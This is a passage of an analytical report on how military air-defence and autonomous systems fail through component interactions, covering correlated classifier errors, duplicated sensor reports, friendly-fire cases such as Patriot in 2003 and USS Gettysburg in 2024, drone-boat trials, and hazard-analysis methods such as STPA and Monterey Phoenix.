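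Comparing models in pairs can underestimate the risk that all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the joint errors of every pair predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number of cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But Chen also proves more generally that the errors of pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails.

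Suppose the ships fire only when all three classifiers label a track hostile. On 10,000 friendly tracks, each classifier errs 500 times and each pair errs together 25 times, exactly as independence predicts. If all three were fully independent, they would err together on about one track, but the pairwise counts are consistent with any number from 0 to 25. A test team therefore has to count the joint failures of all three directly.

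None of these studies examined classifiers of radar tracks, so their figures do not apply to the ships. The ships' classifiers probably share errors too, though. Rival companies have enormous amounts of text to choose from when training language models, yet their models still make the same mistakes. Suppliers of military classifiers have far fewer recordings to train on, and may all receive them from the same customer.

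### One report counted three times

Components in a network can also appear to agree when only one of them has made a classification. Suppose that 10% of tracks are hostile and that a classifier mislabels 5% of hostile tracks and 5% of friendly ones. Of 200 tracks, 20 are hostile, and the classifier labels 19 of them correctly. It also labels nine of the 180 friendly tracks as hostile. Of the 28 tracks labelled hostile, therefore, only 19 (68%) are hostile.

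Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any label, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 9. A hostile label is 19 times as likely for a hostile track as for a friendly one (95% against 5%), so one such label raises the odds to 19 to 9. Three independent hostile labels multiply the odds by 19 three times, which gives 6,859 to 9, or a 99.9% probability that the track is hostile.

Now suppose that only ship B has the aircraft on radar. B labels it hostile and sends the label to A and C. Ship A passes it on to C as part of its own air picture, and C's version comes back to B. If the software counts each report as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 19 three times and displays a probability of 99.9%, when the true probability is still 68%. Nine of the 28 tracks labelled hostile are friendly, but an operator relying on the display would expect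 almost none to be.

Specialists in sensor fusion call this double counting "data incest". *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the tracking software Stone Soup, reproduces it with only two sensors. One sensor's data reaches the central computer by two routes, which form a triangle in the network, and the computer then overstates the certainty of its estimates. The double counting comes entirely from the way the nodes connect, so it can happen even when each node fuses its inputs correctly by its own rules.

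### Tagging the origin of data

The obvious remedy for repeated reports is to label each with the sensor that produced it and the time of the measurement. Ship C would then count the reports from A and B only once, because their labels would show the same origin.

This becomes harder once ships exchange fused tracks instead of raw reports. If B has built a track from fifty measurements, some of them from A, C cannot simply subtract A's information. *Decentralized Data Fusion*, by Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, describes keeping track of such common information as generally cumbersome and sometimes impossible. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) proposes an algorithm that does so without a central computer and limits the extra data by replacing part of the exact record with a bound. Every ship also has to preserve the tags,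 including ships from allied navies that may not want to reveal which sensor made a detection. The tags expose only repeated reports, so they would not show that three classifiers had the same training data, because each classifier would carry a different tag.

### Fusion that assumes the worst

Covariance intersection avoids the need to know where the data came from. It combines two estimates in a way that remains safe however much they overlap. For one quantity, such as an aircraft's distance, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two estimates and *P*₁ and *P*₂ their variances (the squares of their typical errors). The method picks a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and calculates

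1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* × (*w* *x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂/*P*₂).

Ordinary fusion of independent estimates uses the same formulas without the weights. Because the weights add up to one, covariance intersection doesn't reduce the estimated error when the same estimate is counted twice. Suppose two reports each give an aircraft's distance with a typical error of 100 metres. Ordinary fusion gives an error of 71 metres, which is too low if the second report is a copy of the first. Covariance intersection leaves the error at 100 metres. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, by Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), confirms that the method never understates the error, whatever the unknown correlation, provided the two original error estimates aren't too low.

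Covariance intersection loses precision when the two reports are in fact independent. In that case 71 metres was the right answer, and the method gained nothing from the second report. *State Estimation* (2026) describes pessimistic results as the method's main drawback, because it cannot exploit independent information. The loss is smaller when the ships observe from different directions. If A knows an aircraft's east-west position to 10 metres and its north-south position to 100, and B knows the reverse, covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 14 metres in both directions, while ordinary fusion would give 10.

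The same idea works for labels. If each of three reports gets a weight of one third, three copies of a hostile label leave the probability at 68%, which is correct because copies add no evidence. But three independent labels would also give 68%, even though they justify 99.9%, and a crew that discounts independent confirmation may hold fire during a real attack. Cautious fusion therefore makes most sense where the overlap between reports is unknown, and origin tags are worth adding where they let a ship give independent reports full weight.

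### Different suppliers

Tags and cautious fusion will not correct an error that all three classifiers learned. Correcting it requires at least one component that fails on different tracks from the others, and the usual proposal is to buy from several suppliers. The evidence suggests this helps less than its cost would imply. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder set, the correlations were closer, at 0.40 and 0.38.

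Using a different type of sensor probably makes errors more independent than using a different supplier. A thermal camera does not share the radars' trouble with a particular frequency band, though it works less well in cloud. Separate training data may help for the same reason. A buyer should measure how often the systems fail together rather than count the suppliers. The buyer could use the measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which is the number of times two models give the same wrong answer divided by the number of times at least one of them is wrong. This would be 2.6% for two classifiers with independent 5% error rates and 100% for identical classifiers.

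Such a measurement can show that models share errors, but it cannot prove that shared errors are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so ruling out a joint failure rate of 1 in a million would take about three million.

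Diverse components can also be used to raise an alarm when they disagree, instead of voting on the answer. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap control of the Airbus A310, where two different programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their results diverged. The aircraft could still fly and land safely without it. A warship under attack has no equally safe fallback, since holding fire may be as dangerous as firing. The operator can still use disagreement between classifiers to decide which tracks to examine more closely, if there is time.

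### The case for common models

Using one model on all three ships has advantages. Vignard points out that systems from different suppliers may behave unexpectedly when they interact, even within one country's arsenal. A common standard reduces that risk, but a flaw in shared code is present in every weapon that runs it. Vignard leaves governments to balance these risks.

A common model takes less testing. If a navy needs 3,000 trials to qualify one classifier, it needs 9,000 for three different ones, before it tests any combination of them. A common model is also easier to connect to the planner, which needs only one confidence threshold instead of one for each model. When engineers find a fault, one correction fixes it on all three ships, although identical copies can still behave differently if they receive different data. The danger is that an enemy who knows of a fault could use it against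 every ship before engineers fix it. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws go unrepaired for ten months on average.

A navy could also spend the money it saves on improving the common model. Suppose this lowers the model's error rate from 5% to 2%. Three copies then err together on 2% of tracks. Three different classifiers, each with a 5% error rate, do better by majority vote only if they share less than a third of their errors, which corresponds to a score of about 22% for each pair on the measure of joint errors described above. A navy that found a higher score in its own trials would do better to buy the single improved model and spend the remaining money on a second kind of sensor.

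## What accidents and field trials show

The aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* lost two fighters within nine days in 2025, one to a component failure and one to an interaction failure. On 6 May a damper malfunctioned in the mechanism of an arresting wire, the cable that stops a landing jet. The wire failed, and that one fault was enough to lose the aircraft. The other fighter and its tow tractor went overboard from the hangar bay on 28 April while the ship manoeuvred to evade a missile. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the aircraft's brakes failed, and the bridge, flight deck control and hangar control did not communicate well enough. The brake failure and the manoeuvre would each probably have done little harm alone.

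Two questions separate the cases:

1. Did any part depart from its specification? If none did and harm still followed, it was an interaction failure.
2. If a part did, would its fault have caused the harm with everything else in the state the designers assumed? If so, it was a component failure. If the harm also needed something from the other parts, it was an interaction failure.

In the three-ship example, a launcher that fires without a command is a component failure. When the planner shortens the radar dwells, classifier errors rise from 5% to 20%. This is an interaction failure, because every part still meets its specification.

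Whether a failure counts as a component fault depends partly on the specification. If the specification requires a radar to warn the crew when its performance drops, a missing warning is a component fault, but without that requirement it is a problem with how the radar and crew interact. Investigators rarely publish specifications and do not usually sort accidents this way, so classifying a real accident takes some judgement.

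### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. Patriot classified targets using rules that engineers had written, not a model trained on data.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated the system's performance, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of Army work on its operators. Between them they describe four parts that contributed:

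- Classification software. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile.
- Identification friend or foe (IFF). This equipment sends a coded challenge to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. The version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly.
- Data links. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships had no reliable common picture, and a battery's link to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.
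- Operators. They saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains, and their training had taught them to trust the software. In the Tornado case they had less than ten seconds to decide.

This was an interaction failure of the second sort, in which faults did harm only in combination. Patriot's assigned role in that war was to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. An unanswered IFF challenge would probably have done no harm if the software had classified the aircraft correctly. A working IFF reply, or a track from another radar, could have revealed the misclassification. The Board cautioned that the incidents involved complex chains of events and that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so how much each fault contributed remains uncertain.

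The main weaknesses were already known. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board remained puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had also shown that the system misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in software upgrades, and operators did not learn about it in training. The Army relied on operators to catch the errors, but no one had tested whether they could.

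Meanwhile, the crews were losing skills that this assumption required. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded.

The war gave rare errors many chances to occur. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. At that rate, a trial with 3,000 friendly flights would have had an 86% chance of ending without a shoot-down. But the two shoot-downs made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Testers could see the danger without a shoot-down, because misidentifications are more common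 than mistaken launches and had already occurred in tests.

The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage. But it found that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended repairing IFF, sharing tracks between systems and giving operators more control.

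### USS Gettysburg in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the *Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. *Gettysburg* uses Aegis, a highly automated combat system, but neither the Navy's summary nor the press accounts of its investigation mention a machine-learning component.

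Most of the crew's ways of recognising a friendly aircraft worked badly that night, according to the fullest account, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Identification friend or foe (IFF) was failing intermittently, and Link 16, a data link over which aircraft and ships exchange positions, had dropped out repeatedly. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

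The people interpreting this picture also lacked information. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch changed while the fighters were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was faulty. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system marked the two fighters as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces had been firing at the group.

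A crew that does not know its IFF set has failed can overestimate the chance that a silent track is hostile. Suppose, using invented figures, that one unidentified track in ten is hostile, that a working set gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft, and that no enemy replies. Silence is then 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, so the odds that a silent track is hostile rise from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of 85%. If the set is dead, friends and enemies are equally silent and the probability stays at 10%, but a crew unaware of the fault would still estimate 85%. Similar figures would lead to the same kind of mistake.

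Operators had seen IFF fail for weeks, but the reports did not travel properly up the chain of command. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that a software problem between Aegis and IFF affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. *Gettysburg* had also sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had taken no part in planning the strikes that the group's aircraft flew that evening.

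The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They also found that the operators should have recognized the aircraft as friendly from several pieces of information. In its short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, weak cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge a doubtful decision strongly enough. The summary leaves out the equipment faults, so anyone who read only that would think human error alone caused the accident.

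The fuller accounts describe an interaction failure. A crew that knew about the IFF fault could have discounted the missing replies, and working IFF would probably have identified the aircraft even to a crew that had barely trained with the group. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions in the public version of the 152-page report, so it is harder to judge how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

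### Drone boats in 2025

The US Navy's trials of autonomous boats involve newer technology, but the evidence from them is weaker. It comes from press reports and company statements rather than official findings, and it does not show whether a learned component caused any of the failures.

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Crews towed boats to shore until nine the next morning. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that without an immediate correction there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life".

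The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the Journal's report, puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. But Anduril mentions only "several" that needed a tow, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company attributes the incident to a software fault that it later fixed. It argues that large trials, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for such problems to appear.

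That is a fair defence of holding the trials, though it does not answer the sailors' complaint about how Anduril's staff behaved during this one. Stopping is a sensible response to bad input for one boat on an empty sea, but a dozen boats that stop together obstruct every vessel around them. If Lattice idled the boats by design, each one worked as intended and the hazard came from the number of boats and their surroundings. If the idling was a fault, the incident was closer to one software failure repeated in every boat. Determining which it was would require the specification and the boats' logs.

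A stopped boat did cause a collision two months later, during a July test off California. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, wrote that one autonomous boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix the software, a rival manufacturer's boat struck it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

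If that source is right, the problem lay in how two suppliers' products interacted, and neither supplier's own tests would necessarily have found it. But the collision may instead have been largely a component failure, if the moving boat's specification required it to detect and avoid a stationary vessel and its sensors failed to detect one.

The boats' dependence on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is easier to interpret. A global outage in the summer of 2025 left two dozen boats drifting for nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, which relays a Reuters report. This was a common-cause failure, since the boats all relied on the same link. In a test that April, the connection had also struggled when many vehicles used it at once. A test with one boat could not have revealed this capacity limit, because the other boats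 used up the capacity.

Some failures of uncrewed systems have nothing to do with autonomy. The Daily Upside reports that in August 2025, before a planned Air Force test flight, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter developed by Anduril. A piloted aircraft could have had the same component failure.

### AI targeting in Operation Epic Fury

In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that the combination generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It cites a Washington Post report for this figure and Pentagon data for the total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Neither figure measures how often the AI was wrong.

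They also don't show how carefully people checked the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but several reviewers can work at once. Ten minutes of one reviewer's time per target would add up to about 167 hours, which 21 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. Whether human approval was a real check depends on how many reviewers there were, what evidence they saw besides the AI's output, and how often they rejected a target.

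Critics dispute that approval of this kind amounts to control. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The debate has also touched on a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. AI was widely used in the campaign, but that does not establish that an AI component helped select the school. Counting the strike as an interaction failure would require evidence of what each part of the targeting process did.

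### Were the accidents to be expected?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators cannot easily see or anticipate. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for stopping or improvising. Sooner or later, small faults combine in a way nobody planned for, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

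Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with Knight showed that separately written programs share errors, explains accidents differently in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), as failures of control. A safe system has constraints, such as never firing at a friendly aircraft, and people and machines that enforce them. These people and machines rely on a model of the situation, which has to match reality. When feedback is missing or wrong, the model no longer matches reality, and a decision that looks reasonable becomes dangerous. Designers can prevent this by working out early which constraints the system needs and what information is needed to enforce them. Leveson has developed a hazard analysis method for this.

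At the moment of firing, both shoot-downs look like the accidents Perrow describes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to act. *Gettysburg* launched both missiles within about a minute, but the battle watch captain did not order it to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By the time anyone understood what was happening, intervening could at best have protected a third fighter, which the cruiser had also targeted.

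Leveson's account better fits the months and years before the accidents. The exact combination of faults may have been new, but people in each organisation knew about most of the individual faults. That information did not reach those who had to act on it. The *Gettysburg* crew believed that IFF was working and that no friendly aircraft were still in the air. Patriot's users believed that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles, although tests had shown that it could. In both cases, someone could have supplied the specific feedback that was missing.

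The official verdicts on the *Truman* group's accidents are weak support for Leveson. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials stressed that all four accidents were preventable. But one of the four was the loss of a fighter from the hangar bay, and according to the Navy's own summary, everyone involved in that accident acted within standard procedures. Investigators who know how an accident ended can nearly always find a step that would have stopped it. Perrow could accept every such finding and still doubt that an organisation will identify all the right steps beforehand. The weakness of Leveson's account is that one can describe almost any accident afterwards as the result of a missing control.

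A better test is whether the remedies work. After 2003, the Army rewrote Patriot's software to address many of the problems and tried it in an operational test with a new command centre, meant to give crews a better view of the air battle. Hawley found that wrongful engagements of friendly aircraft, and the dropped or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", as Perrow would have expected. However, Hawley also found that the test unit's training had missed its goals and repeated many known mistakes, so the Army had not really tested the full remedy. The episode better supports the narrower conclusion that an organisation can identify a missing control and still fail to supply it.

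Which theory is more useful also depends on how much time a crew has. Waiting for a second identification protects friendly aircraft but gives a real missile more time to arrive, so a designer cannot fully enforce both constraints when a crew has ten seconds. Perrow's pessimism is most convincing in such cases. The drone-boat trials were far more loosely coupled. When the boats idled in May, crews had all night to tow them away, so a fault that might have been disastrous in combat was an expensive nuisance. Designers can sometimes create such slack, for example by giving returning aircraft a safe corridor, as the Defense Science Board recommended.

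### Does AI bring anything new?

The Atlantic Council's 2026 report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. However, it argues that the consequences grow once commanders depend on AI, and that AI's speed and opacity create more room for human error. Using Perrow's term, the report warns that increasingly complex AI-enabled systems can lead to "normal accidents", which make it hard to tell enemy interference from a malfunction. Its evidence comes from expert interviews, a workshop, a survey of trends and imagined scenarios rather than an analysis of past accidents.

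The accident record partly supports the argument. Wrong labels, misplaced trust and broken links between systems all contributed to shoot-downs that involved no machine learning. The warning about interference is also plausible, because the new watch on *Gettysburg* did not know that IFF was faulty and so could not have judged whether an enemy had caused the fault.

But accidents in systems without learned components cannot show that learned components add nothing. The Patriot and *Gettysburg* accidents provide little evidence about the effects of input shift or retraining. These may still count as differences of degree, but they matter to a test team. Patriot's misclassification problem persisted through successive software versions, so early tests gave a useful warning about the system used in war.

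When a model is replaced frequently, its users get less of this kind of warning. Kane and Chaudhry note that generative models change constantly, and that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. At ten live trials a day, a team could complete 300 trials in that time. If none failed, the team could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft at a per-sortie rate about 200 times lower than that. Simulation could supply many more trials, if it reproduced the crowded skies, faulty links and misinformed crews that turned small faults into shoot-downs.

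## Finding harmful interactions before the system is built

Engineers can look for interaction failures while a system exists only as a design, when they can correct a problem by changing the design instead of refitting equipment. They usually begin by mapping each message, its sender and its receiver, and asking how the message could do harm. Then they use a computer to simulate combinations of events that people would overlook.

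### Mapping who sends what to whom

For the three ships, a first map has seven kinds of connection.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Classifier | Tracks |
| Classifier | Planner | Labels with confidence scores |
| Each ship | The other two ships | Tracks and labels |
| Planner | Radar | Dwell time for each object |
| Planner | Operator | Proposed engagements |
| Operator | Planner | Approval or refusal |
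| Planner | Launcher | Commitment of an interceptor |

Even this short list lets an engineer trace a closed loop from radar to classifier to planner and back to the radar. Because of this loop, the planner's choices change the classifier's inputs, which the engineer could not learn from the classifier's specification alone.

Engineers on large projects draw such maps in SysML, a standard graphical language for describing systems. *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King et al., 2024) describes what a SysML model can record about an AI component. Block diagrams show its inputs and outputs and the conventional parts on either side. Constraints set the acceptable range of its outputs. Its specification can name the type of model, the product it derives from, the training data, and any data it has taken in since deployment. Other diagrams separate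 the AI component's tasks from human decisions, or list the conditions in which the system has to work, which testers can compare with the training data.

Suppose the classifier's entry records that every training track had a dwell of at least 40 milliseconds, while the planner's entry allows dwells from 10 to 100 milliseconds. A program can compare the two ranges and flag the mismatch that raises the error rate from 5% to 20% under load, but only if people thought to record dwell in both entries.

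Pomales and colleagues developed their recommendations using an Army Research Laboratory model of an autonomous ground vehicle, to which they added an AI planner. They plan to measure how much the recommendations help testers and to explore systems in which several AI models work together, as on the ships. They caution that drawing a model does not give an AI component common sense, and that rigorous behavioural testing is still necessary.

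### STPA, step by step

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson derived from her theory that accidents are failures of control.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. For the ships, it is enough to consider two losses, the group shooting down a friendly aircraft and an attacker hitting a ship. The hazard for the first is that an interceptor is committed to a friendly aircraft, and the hazard for the second is that a hostile aircraft is within range with no interceptor committed to it.

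The second step turns the map into a control structure, which shows who commands whom and what feedback each controller receives. The operator controls the planner, which controls the launchers and the radars, and the labels serve as feedback. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which can be out of date.

In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, shown here for the planner's command to commit an interceptor.

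| How the command can be unsafe | On the ships | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A hostile track is within range and the planner commits nothing | A ship is hit |
| Given | The planner commits an interceptor to a track already labelled friendly | A friendly aircraft is shot down |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner commits when the attacker is too close to intercept | A ship is hit |
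| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The commitment stays in force after the label changes to friendly | A friendly aircraft is shot down |

The last row is easy to overlook, because the planner's decision was correct when it was made. The fourth step asks how it could happen, and the answer is a set of causal scenarios. One of them runs as follows:

- At 0 seconds, ship B's classifier labels an aircraft hostile.
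- At 1 second, the planner commits one of ship A's interceptors and asks the operator for approval.
- At 4 seconds, the aircraft turns, B's radar gets a better view, and B's classifier changes the label to friendly.
- At 5 seconds, the operator approves. The screen still shows "hostile".
- At 6 seconds, the correction reaches A after a two-second delay on the data link.
- At 7 seconds, A fires.

The correction arrived one second before the launch but had no effect, because the planner was specified to read the label only once, when it committed the interceptor. Every component worked as specified. Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed this problem, because such a test ends when the classifier gives its output.

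Other scenarios lead to the same unsafe command. The link may lose the correction, and the planner may be unable to distinguish an old label from a current one. The planner may withdraw the commitment, but the launcher may ignore withdrawals once the operator has approved. Or A and C may still hold copies of B's first label, and a planner that uses the majority label will then use the old one despite B's correction.

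Each scenario gives engineers a requirement to write into the design. The planner has to recheck the label immediately before launch. Labels need a time stamp and an expiry time. The launcher has to accept a withdrawal until the missile leaves, and the planner has to count copies of one label only once.

Requirements can also conflict, and analysts can find the conflicts by listing contexts systematically. If two ships each label the same object hostile or friendly, and there either is or isn't time for another radar look, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. For each one, analysts ask whether committing an interceptor would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. Both choices are hazardous in the two contexts where the labels differ and there is no time for another look. STPA cannot determine what the planner should do in those contexts, so either a commander has to decide which loss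 to risk or a designer has to change the design to give the ships more time.

STPA needs no working software, and it shows how a harmful interaction could arise as well as warning that one might. It does not produce probabilities, so analysts cannot use it to tell whether the stale label would turn up once a week or once in the life of the ship. The results also depend on who does the analysis. If the analysts leave a connection out of the control structure, they will not examine the commands or feedback that pass through it.

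### Tracing failures between people and machines

STPA treats the operator as one more controller. A newer method looks more closely at what passes between person and machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, begin with an activity diagram, which sets out the actions of each participant in its own lane. Both the person and the machine go through a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The method has five steps:

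1. Draw the activities and decision cycles.
2. Mark every point where one participant's action feeds another's.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each of these points.
4. Rewrite the failures that apply in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from two sets of questions. The first is about the user's intentions, and covers whether the operator uses the output as the designer meant, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it. The second is about the machine's accuracy, persistent bias, variation in output when the same input is repeated, sensitivity to small changes, handling of uncertainty, and performance near the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

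The paper's worked example is an invented air-traffic aid, although the abstract mentions an example from command and control. The aid recommends a landing sequence when an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. One failure in the example is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. Tracing the effects of this failure shows that the controller may learn to ignore the aid or may follow it without understanding it. Tracing back from the failure gives two possible causes: unusual data at the edge of the design conditions, and a recommendation that shifts with every small change in its inputs.

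The second cause applies to the ships and exposes a flaw in the remedy for stale labels. Suppose the planner withdraws an interceptor whenever a label changes to friendly, and the classifier relabels each track 20 times during an engagement. If each relabelling has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that the classifier calls a hostile aircraft friendly at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The planner would keep withdrawing interceptors from real attackers. Larwood and colleagues suggest following an unstable part with one that damps the changes. If the planner waits for two friendly labels in a row, the chance of a mistaken withdrawal falls to about 4%, but the planner reacts one update later to a genuine correction. Real errors tend to persist from one update to the next, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

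Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing step, which they consider specific to each system, and they do not present their questions as a complete list. They also report no trial in which the method found faults that other analyses had missed. For now, the method is a well-organised checklist that takes little effort to apply to any diagram a project already has.

### Listing every sequence of events

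People who write scenarios by hand tend to write the ones they expect. *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix* (Giammarco, 2022) says that tools that favour known and wanted behaviour regularly lead users to underestimate how many possibilities there are. Monterey Phoenix, a modelling language and tool that Mikhail Auguston developed at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, generates scenarios automatically. According to *Verification and Validation (V&V) of System Behavior Specifications*, a presentation from SERC, a US university research centre, this lets people spend more time on the requirements instead of drawing a limited set of cases.

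The modeller describes what each participant can do, including alternatives and repetitions, and adds rules that connect the participants. The tool then generates every scenario the rules permit within the scope, which is a limit on how many times anything can repeat.

Suppose that, in a model of the three ships, each ship's "hostile" label for an aircraft can stay unchanged or switch to friendly before the operator approves, between approval and launch, or after launch. These four possibilities per ship give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 scenarios. Unless a rule makes the planner withdraw, ship A fires in all of them. In 56, at least one ship has relabelled the aircraft as friendly before launch, and in 32 at least two have.

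An engineer might add a rule that two friendly labels stop the launch, and generate the scenarios again. Ship A still fires in 32 of them, and in 24 of those exactly one ship has applied a friendly label. Someone then has to decide whether one friendly label should be enough to stop the launch, a question that a few hand-drawn scenarios might never have raised. Although 56 of the 64 scenarios contain a correction before launch, these counts are not probabilities and do not show how often labels change at sea.

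Giammarco (2017) lists several findings from student projects that used the tool. In a model of a drone on a disaster-relief mission, the drone reported that its status was acceptable, and the operator then ordered it to abort for no apparent reason. The rules permitted this because nothing tied the order to the drone's condition. The sequence could point to a missing requirement, or the operator could have a good reason that the model left out, such as bad weather. A person has to judge the sequence because the tool can only produce it.

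A model of an order-processing system gave a clearer result, showing that an order could stay in a waiting state forever after the customer cancelled it. The fix was to require every transaction to end as either cancelled or delivered. The ships need a similar rule that every commitment must end in a launch, a withdrawal or an expiry. Otherwise, interceptors will stay reserved for targets that no longer exist.

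These faults were in models, and Giammarco's list does not show whether the finished systems would have had them. Revill (2016), in *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, applied the approach to drone swarms, where the number of scenarios grows much faster. If one aircraft has 64 scenarios, two have 4,096, three have 262,144 and ten have about a billion billion.

Users therefore keep the scope small and assume that most design errors show up in small cases. This is reasonable for the stale label, which can occur with only one aircraft, but not for the radar dwells, because the planner shortens them only when many objects are in the air. A model with three aircraft would never reach that point, even if the tool listed every scenario. The Naval Postgraduate School claims only that Monterey Phoenix exposes "certain types" of emergent behaviour.

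### Searching simulations for hazards

Agent-based simulation can model crowded airspace. The modeller writes a small program with its own rules for each ship, aircraft and operator, then runs the programs together and observes how they interact. Distances, delays and workloads have specific values, so the planner can run short of radar time as it would at sea. However, each run is one sample from an enormous number of possible runs, so the simulations cover only a small share of what could happen.

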